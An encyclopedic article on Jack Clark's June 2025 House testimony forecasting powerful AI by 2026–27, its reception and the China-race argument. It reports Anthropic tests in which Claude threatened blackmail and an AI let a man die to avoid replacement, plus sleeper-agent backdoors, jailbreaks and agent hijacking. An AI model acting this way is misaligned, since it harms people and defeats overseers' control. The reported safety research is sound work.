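# Jack Clark's June 2025 House testimony forecasting powerful AI by 2026–27

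## The hearing and what Clark told Congress

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it could be possible to build "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Clark argued that the United States must build it before China does and must also make it safe. He asked Congress for tighter limits on chip sales to China, federal testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI across the government.

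Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models. Clark had earlier led policy at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. He testified as an expert with a stake in the subject, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and, by its own account, had already put versions of Claude into all 18 US intelligence agencies.

The committee, known for short as the House Select Committee on China, deals with America's rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. It investigates Chinese conduct and recommends policy, but it cannot advance bills. The hearing ran from 9:11 to 10:51 a.m. in a room of the Capitol Visitor Center, with eight members present from each party, according to the official transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi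 of Illinois was the ranking member, or senior Democrat.

### Why June 2025

In its notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the committee said the hearing would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. The more immediate background was the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It came closer to the American frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time) than many people in Washington had thought a Chinese model could.

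R1 also raised awkward questions about US export controls on chips. Training and running a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or "compute", most of it from specialised chips designed by American firms, above all Nvidia. The controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips and related technology to China and some other countries. If a Chinese company could nearly match American ones anyway, the controls either had gaps or had come too late. In April, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had published the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, as The Tribune noted in *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act'*.

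On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), which went to the House Oversight Committee. Under the bill, a federal procurement council would keep a public list of AI from foreign adversaries (then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), and agencies would face restrictions on using it (Akin, *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025). In his opening remarks, Moolenaar also promoted the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips and require companies to tell the government when they detect chips being diverted. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether the federal government should stop handing its data to China, as the No Adversarial AI Act was meant to ensure. Clark called the idea "eminently sensible" and added that Anthropic would want to read the details.

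Meanwhile, the Senate was days from voting on President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which still contained a moratorium on state AI laws. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published by the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reported that a group with funding from Meta was spending seven figures that week on advertisements for the moratorium, while several Republican senators wrote to their leader on the day of the hearing asking him to remove it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). At the hearing, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican who worried about a patchwork of state rules, and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted states to keep some room to experiment, both asked the witnesses about state AI laws.

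### The other two witnesses

Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. He began his written *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) by saying that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to predict how AI will develop or when people will adopt it. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's forecast of powerful AI by 2026–27, though nobody at the hearing compared the two. Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that takes in other countries' innovations and improves on them. He thought the United States could lose by letting its fears slow it down or by carelessly letting China take its innovations and data. He seemed to worry more about the first. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety could slow progress, Mahnken answered "Absolutely".

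Mark Beall, head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told members the country was in two races. The first was a contest with China for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, which he called great-power politics "played with new pieces". The second was toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Beall said China was not the real opponent in that race, which he called "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

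Beall's written statement (2025) goes further than his spoken testimony. In it, he writes that the second race is also against "our own creation" and "cannot be won – only survived", and that the two countries may need a treaty. When he spoke, he left out the treaty and proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing in case very powerful and uncontrollable systems looked imminent. He also asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

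Clark and Beall agreed on a good deal, including chip controls and government testing, but they described the AI race differently. Clark spoke of a single race that America should win, though he thought the win would be worth having only if the technology was safe. Beall described a second race that no one would win. The two positions are compatible if "powerful AI" means something short of superintelligence, but that distinction is hard to maintain. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, which treats Beall's second race as winnable. Beall addressed this in another talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, where he warned that conflating the races "invites catastrophe".

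### Clark's statement

Clark spoke third. He began by saying that America can win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning is "necessary, but not sufficient" because the country also has to get safety right. He then explained what he meant by powerful AI, using Anthropic's image of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and forecast its arrival by 2026–27.

Clark, an immigrant who had become a US citizen a few years earlier, then explained why he wanted America to win. He said that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from democracies would serve humanity better, and AI from authoritarian states would carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its individual builders wanted.

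Clark then called AI a problem of proliferation as much as of great-power competition, and he named two risks. The first is misuse, because a model that gets better at biology also gets better at the dangerous parts of biology. He said that Anthropic could reduce this risk through testing and controls, and that DeepSeek's models lacked such protections. The second is accidents, in which an AI system does something its creators never intended. As an example, he described an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, facing replacement at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible.

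His three requests followed from this:

- The government should maintain and strengthen export controls on advanced chips to China.
- It should pay for more federal capacity to test AI models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- It should speed up the use of AI in federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies.

CAISI is a small body inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It was the US AI Safety Institute until shortly before the hearing. The Trump administration converted it and gave it a stronger mandate to promote innovation, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, including one that Anthropic signed in August 2024.

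Clark's spoken statement follows the main text of his written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) almost word for word. One of the few additions is a short remark on export controls, "This all runs through compute." The written testimony also includes a much longer addendum in five parts, on export controls, testing, government adoption, DeepSeek and energy. Members would have had to read the addendum to learn that Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights (the trained parameters), or to see the scores from its tests of DeepSeek.

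The addendum also calls for 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Energy is not among the three requests, but when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for the main thing the country was failing to do, Clark chose power. He put compute second and the government's ability to set standards and assure safety third. His ranking is probably a better guide than the formal list to what Anthropic thought was holding American developers back.

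On 10 September, Clark submitted written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2025), to Moulton and to Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat. By then the administration had decided to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Clark objected that the sales would help China during the "2026-2027 window" in which Anthropic expected very powerful systems to emerge. He also asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, which he had not requested in June.

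### How people received the hearing

People who follow AI policy closely were surprised, mostly pleasantly. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote that lawmakers had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago". Much of the evidence came from the members' own remarks. Krishnamoorthi had played a film clip of a "rogue AI army" and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. Johnson had said that the testimony probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Hashim admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking, because Congress seemed ready to pass the moratorium that same week.

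Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the session "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this verdict in *Congress Asks Better Questions* but was less enthusiastic. He thought most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China that assumed its own conclusion, though some of the questions were excellent.

The transcript supports both men's accounts, because Wildeford was judging by a low standard. Of the fourteen members who questioned the witnesses, four (Krishnamoorthi, Moran, Neal Dunn of Florida and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii) asked about AI that deceives people, escapes control or does its own research. The other ten asked mainly about chips, energy, jobs, regulation and Chinese conduct. Tokuda asked the most far-reaching question, which was whether a loss of control by any state, including America, could produce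 an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. She had run out of time and asked the panel to reply in writing, but Clark's September answers do not include a reply to her.

Mowshowitz was also frustrated with Clark. He thought Clark had said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink". For example, when Dunn asked whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment, Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. That answer explains how the public would hear about a dangerous model, but does little to explain why the model would not be dangerous. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Clark had reasons to be careful. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him about conflicts of interest and brought up his colleagues' ties to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a large funder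 of AI safety work. Clark answered that Anthropic's goal was to "win the race" and make technology that people can rely on. Mowshowitz acknowledged that Clark was in a difficult position but still thought the answer was a poor choice.

Others took the hearing as a sign of how Washington's thinking on AI was changing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Abby Babby (2025), in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, advised advocates to stop telling policymakers that AI is a big deal, since they already knew, and start telling them what to do about it. This overestimated Congress as a whole. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a later survey of every member's public statements, found few who took AGI seriously and no clear party divide among them. The survey is rough, because one AI model gathered the statements and another scored them, but it is a useful check on impressions from a single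 committee that had chosen the subject.

General news outlets gave the hearing modest coverage and paid very little attention to Clark's forecast. The Washington Times (2025) and a news story carried by MarketBeat both led with the No Adversarial AI Act. Fox Business, in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, reported the argument between Johnson and the witnesses and quoted Clark on the need for a federal framework, but left out his date for powerful AI. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), which drew on an interview with him before the session, also left it out. Clark told Semafor that China was "building tons of nuclear plants" and so was well placed to power large amounts of compute. Asked about data centres in the Gulf, he said that America could build some abroad but should build most at home.

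Future Perfect's column *The One Big Beautiful Bill is one big disaster for AI* (2025) contrasted the members' alarm at the hearing with what the Senate was doing at the same time, including an attempt to tax the clean energy that data centres would need.

Readers were more likely to see the forecast in the trade press. IT Brew reported it under the headline *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems*, although the testimony asked the government to control proliferation. Nimitz Tech's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a summary for people who track hearings, also included the forecast. Clark repeatedly cited his timeline at the hearing, but none of the fourteen members asked him what the date was based on. He told LaHood that "truly transformative technology" would arrive at the end of 2026, and gave Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, the same window as a deadline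 for agreeing on safety tests.

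## The forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and how it stands

Clark took the term "powerful AI" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defined it in an October 2024 essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition word for word. He means an AI model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
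- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can go off and do tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
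- The copies can work separately or together.

Anthropic loosened Amodei's definition in March 2025, in a submission advising the White House on its AI plans. Anthropic (2025) required only intellect "matching or exceeding" a Nobel winner's, and left out the millions of copies, the speed and the requirement to beat the most capable humans at remote work. In his spoken statement, Clark listed no criteria and mentioned only the "country of geniuses" and "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities". Amodei's version is the fairest standard for judging the forecast, because Anthropic referred readers to his essay.

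### How "could" became "expect"

Amodei was cautious about the date at first, writing in the 2024 essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he then told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely one, though he would bet on powerful AI arriving this decade.

Anthropic kept the hedge in its March 2025 submission, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about the submission, however, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which does not contain it. The post changed a possibility into an expectation and cut most of 2027 from the window. In the submission, Anthropic also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this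 Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Clark used both versions of the forecast at the hearing, along with a few others. His prepared statement that the technology "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" combined the submission's verb with the post's dates. He told LaHood that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so", which runs to late December 2026, and that "End of 2026 is when we expect" transformative technology. He told Khanna, without hedging, that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027. He gave Moulton a timeline of "single-digit years", which could extend to 2034. He told Tokuda that Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so".

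Clark's remarks are partly consistent. He was stressing urgency to Moulton, while with Tokuda he was discussing social changes that would presumably lag behind the technology. But he also told Tokuda that the systems themselves would come "in several years", which usually means longer than 18 months.

Clark's prepared sentence said only that powerful AI could arrive, so it may have been reasonable even if powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027. The test is whether the chance in June 2025 was big enough to justify warning Congress. He told LaHood that arrival was more likely than not, and a miss would count against that claim, but only modestly. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 6%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 94 to 50, which is less than two to one. If it does happen, the evidence favours the first by 50 to 6,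 or more than eight to one.

Clark did not explain to the committee how he arrived at the date, and Anthropic had offered only thin grounds for it elsewhere. The submission cites "current research trajectories". The blog post adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, then Anthropic's newest products, showed greater ability and autonomy. Amodei later pointed to scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill as developers add compute and training tasks. These are good reasons to expect steady improvement, but they don't yield a date unless someone can say how much compute and training a Nobel-level system would need.

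Amodei made one shorter-term prediction that people could check. In early 2025, he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The first part came true late, and perhaps only at his own company. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

### Greenblatt's critique

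The most careful critique came in November 2025 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic credit for making a forecast at all and then tried to make it testable. On his reading, powerful AI could do three things:

- carry out all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would
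- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at most companies and labs in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

It would not have to do all of this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough compute. Greenblatt would call the forecast false if AI systems obviously could not do any of the three by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, which he still found "very concerning".

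Greenblatt's main argument came from time horizons. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before an AI's success rate falls to 50%. He extended the trend and got a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at 80% success. He guessed that the horizon for real engineering work inside an AI company would be about half as long. Full automation of engineering would mean reliably doing tasks that take a person many months, so Anthropic's date needed progress much faster than the trend.

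He considered several ways the trend might break. AI could speed up AI research, but he thought that even if engineers worked ten times faster, overall progress might be only about 70% faster. A big breakthrough could also help, but he thought those happened roughly once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether, since coding agents had gone from nearly useless to decent in 18 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out a real weakness in the trend, which is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automating an AI company's coding, or whether any finite one does.

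Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026, so Greenblatt wrote some. He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and shortened its timeline to 60% of the original length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

### The checkpoints and what happened

Public measurements don't match Greenblatt's checkpoints exactly, because outsiders rarely see how much faster an AI company's engineers are working. Time horizons are the best substitute for the first half of 2026. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. By early July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

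METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

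| Date | Checkpoint on the way to powerful AI in March 2027 | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes a day's task | Time horizon of about 12 hours, as Clark reported |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two weeks' work | Wiblin put the best models at 12 to 24 hours |
| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times as fast; AI usually completes many months' work | METR found overall progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier rate |
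| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering | No public measurement shows this |

Through the summer, progress was well behind the path to March 2027. By Greenblatt's conversion, 12 hours on METR's tasks meant about six hours on a company's own tasks, short of a full day, and 12 to 24 hours is far from two weeks. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the source scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to 75% in July, but Greenblatt's compressed version needed about 167% of the scenario's pace.

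But progress was also well ahead of what Greenblatt himself expected. He had thought December 2026 would look like his March checkpoint, and by July AI models had probably reached the 16-hour horizon he had projected for the end of the year.

METR's autumn figures are harder to compare with Greenblatt's forecast. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had associated that speed-up with engineers working ten times faster, which he had thought only 15% likely by the end of 2026. This would put Anthropic past his September checkpoint, but I would not take the comparison literally, because his conversion was rough and AI may now be helping with research decisions as well as engineering.

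METR's estimate is uncertain too. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

In 2025, Greenblatt moved towards later dates, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In April 2026 he reversed course and raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

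His main mistake was to underestimate AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. Claude had written a C compiler almost by itself, and Greenblatt's own set-up had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of engineering work. An AI can write tests for such a project and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass. He still found that poor taste and judgement held AI back on work without such checks.

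### Clark's later forecasts

Clark gave his own forecast in *Import AI 455* in May 2026, with a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect it in 2026. That same week, he told Axios it was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028 (*Behind the Curtain*).

Clark had good evidence that AI was getting better at the engineering involved in AI research. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training code for a small language model, a task on which a person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. AI was still behind people at other skills, such as fine-tuning small models, where the best AI systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51%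 for versions made by human researchers. Clark thought most AI research was unglamorous engineering of the kind AI could already do. He kept his 2027 figure lower because AI had not yet shown the creative insight that he thought research sometimes needs.

Whether this contradicts the testimony depends on whether powerful AI has to automate AI research fully. If it does, as Greenblatt assumed, Clark's 30%, spread evenly over 2027, leaves about 10% for the first four months of the year. That is compatible with "could be buildable", but much closer to Greenblatt's 6% than to what Clark told LaHood he expected.

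Two arguments could reconcile these claims, but I don't find them very convincing. The first is that training a successor with no human involved is a stricter test than matching the best researchers. Clark noted that frontier models are an especially hard case because they are expensive and take many people's work. The second is that Amodei's definition requires superiority only in "most" fields. But AI research is mostly remote work, and the definition requires more skill at such work than the most capable humans have. Creative insight, which Clark found missing, is also much of what wins people Nobel Prizes.

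Amodei had also moved his earliest date back, to 2027. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further off.

By October, Clark sounded much bolder. In a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, which he published in his newsletter, he said "the singularity is here" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*). He meant a period in which AI drives scientific and technical progress too fast for people to keep up easily. He pointed to early signs of AI doing frontier science, and said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Greenblatt had criticised a related measure, the share of code that AI writes, for having no clear relationship to useful output. Clark described the singularity as a process that had begun, but did not say that the country of geniuses had arrived.

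### The forecast in December 2026

AI has come furthest on raw intellect, at least in mathematics. In his October lecture, Clark said that people had used AI to propose solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that AI had supplied core insights in many cases. This is the kind of work Amodei meant by "unsolved mathematical theorems", and it weakens Clark's earlier reason for doubting AI's creativity. But Clark had also warned in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually easy for AI. His examples from biology, such as new drug candidates for testing, are promising but much less decisive.

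The requirement to work for days or weeks is partly met. At the pace Wiblin gives, a doubling every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours by December, or nearly two working weeks. This figure is extrapolated because METR ran out of tasks hard enough to measure it. The tasks were also cleanly specified software problems, and by METR's rule of thumb, AI never completes about a third of those at the 50% mark. Wiblin found that AI still struggled with messier work such as running a shop.

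The forecast is probably weakest on AI beating the most capable humans at every kind of remote work. METR's tasks cover only software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, so they provide little evidence about other remote work. In April, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI's taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He thought that unusually fast progress in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, might change this during 2026. Unless that has happened, AI still falls short of the remote worker Amodei described.

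The remaining properties seem to depend more on supply. Clark said that AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself, and a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. But chips are scarce. According to Wiblin, the price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip rose 50% in the seven months to July.

Powerful AI in Amodei's sense does not seem to have arrived, and the forecast Clark gave LaHood, dated to the end of 2026, will almost certainly prove wrong. Early 2027 is still possible. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, which is roughly a doubling of its pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

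The AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. It had brought its dates forward in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and barely moved them in August. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the AI-driven acceleration METR had found was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

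These forecasts are less independent than they look, because the redacted METR report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project and the basis of Cotra's argument. Most of the project's methods put the automated researcher in the second half of 2027 or later, after Greenblatt's July cut-off. If those methods are right, Clark gave fair warning when he said "could" but was too early when he said "expect", perhaps by only a year or so.

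## The argument for beating China and the evidence behind it

Clark gave the committee a date because he wanted America to build powerful AI before China did. His argument for why the order matters has four steps:

1. AI takes after the society that builds it, so AI from authoritarian countries is "inescapably" authoritarian.
2. Powerful AI brings dangers of misuse and accidents wherever it comes from.
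3. American developers test for these dangers and reduce them, and Chinese developers do not.
4. America therefore has to win, but it also has to get safety right, since a careless winner would still face both dangers.

Most of the evidence in Clark's written testimony concerns the third step. He offered little evidence for the first beyond tests of political bias. The fourth doesn't quite follow from the others, because he never explained how an American win would make Chinese models safer. If AI is a proliferation problem, as he said, it matters who gets the technology second as well as who gets it first.

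### Political bias in Chinese models

Mahnken agreed with the first step and expanded on it. According to the House Select Committee on China's transcript, he called China a "low-trust society" whose ruling party would use AI to tighten its control, and said American companies would build AI to help individuals. He also worried that Chinese commanders, who treat war as a science, might trust an algorithm too much and start a war they could not win.

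Mahnken was talking about what governments do with AI, while Clark's claim was about the AI systems themselves. Anthropic had run one test relevant to Clark's claim. Its researchers had the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 moderate online content, with very few instructions about what to allow. The model's ratings consistently followed known Communist Party restrictions. Both versions of R1 were also harsher on content that criticised human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. The testimony gives no figures for these results.

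CAISI, the federal testing body, later found a similar bias, reporting in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as American models. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when people asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. This result is harder to reconcile with Clark's word "inescapably", because a bias that mostly goes away when the user changes language looks more like compliance with Chinese censorship than a fixed trait of the model.

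Nobody at the hearing offered a test of the other half of the claim, that AI from democracies will be better for all of humanity.

### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek

Anthropic tested DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, and the May update, R1-0528. Clark reported that on some of Anthropic's national security tests, each model was about six months behind the American frontier when it came out. The tests included hacking challenges, writing code to make another language model train faster, and designing genetic sequences for pandemic pathogens.

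| Test | Original R1 | R1-0528 | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup in training another model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Claude Sonnet 3.6); 200% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (Claude Sonnet 3.7); over 80 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Refusals on 24 dangerous biology questions | Not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (Claude 4 models) |

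According to Clark's figures, an experienced engineer achieved a 400% speedup on the first test. R1-0528 had improved most at hacking. On one of ten difficult challenges, its success rate rose from zero to about 40%, and it solved three others every time. Claude Sonnet 3.6, though seven months older, still did better on six of the ten.

On the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponisation, however, R1 beat Anthropic's newest models, and both companies' models beat human experts. Clark called this "an interesting exception" and did not explain it. Claude may have lost points by refusing some questions, but Clark didn't say how the test scored refusals.

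The refusal counts support Clark's claim that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards, but Claude refused less often than the hearing suggested. Experts had rated all 24 questions as concerning, and the Claude 4 models answered about half of them. When Haley Stevens wrote to Clark that Claude models "consistently refuse" such requests, Clark repeated the counts without correcting her. After Krishnamoorthi showed that DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia and Claude would not, Clark told him that DeepSeek does no safety work beyond checking for Party doctrine. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused four of the biology questions, so it had at least some safeguards.

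Clark also told the committee that DeepSeek's models "exhibit the same risks" as American ones. By his own numbers, they were mostly less dangerous because they were much less capable. In September he wrote that the R1 models created no "materially new national security risks". The missing safeguards were therefore more of a concern for later models than a danger in 2025.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. It kept its tests private so that developers could not train their models to pass them, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Clark admitted that the government knew more about national security than Anthropic did, and he wanted CAISI to run its own tests.

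CAISI's September 2025 evaluation supported his main points. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

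CAISI is not neutral either. The White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that favour China, reporting in May 2026 that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

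### The blackmail experiment

Clark's example of an accident was Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark added that models from every major AI lab do similar things in tests. He said the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world.

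Krishnamoorthi brought up another experiment, in which an AI called Alex let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed this and said that companies put models into such edge cases to study them.

He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment is weak evidence for that. It shows that an American company looked for a dangerous behaviour, found it and told the public, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to get rid of it. If models from every major lab behave this way, the cause is probably how developers build AI rather than where they work. Clark seemed to treat the problem as unsolved when he told Nathaniel Moran that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

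In his answer to Neal Dunn, he made the better argument that Americans would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones. This is a real advantage over models that a Chinese company keeps to itself, but much less of one over open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for misalignment, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Part of the audit ran the official weights on another company's servers without Moonshot's filters, a kind of test that outsiders can't run on Claude.

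Testing from outside has limits. Dunn asked whether a model could behave well for six months and then change, and Clark said it could. Anthropic had shown that a developer can plant a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that starts when a trigger word or phrase appears in the model's input. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for one. He used this to warn about Chinese models, but sleeper agents would be just as hard to find in an American one. In his written testimony he concluded more broadly that people need to be able to trust the developer, which is a fair reason to care who builds AI. That need for trust also means testing offers less reassurance than Clark suggested to Dunn.

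### Whether safety costs speed

Dusty Johnson raised the most practical objection to "necessary but not sufficient". He thought safety and speed were conflicting values, and asked how much the effort to get safety right might hurt America's chances of winning. Clark answered that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, so safety had made the car market bigger. He said the same would be true of AI, and that "so far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here". Johnson said he wanted to believe this but pointed out that resources are scarce. Mahnken sided with Johnson and said he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

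The car analogy works for some kinds of safety, since businesses will pay for a model that doesn't make things up or leak their data. But an airbag protects the person who buys the car, while a refusal to help with a biological weapon protects strangers, and few customers will pay extra for that. Clark seemed less sure later in the hearing. When Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks, Clark said the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

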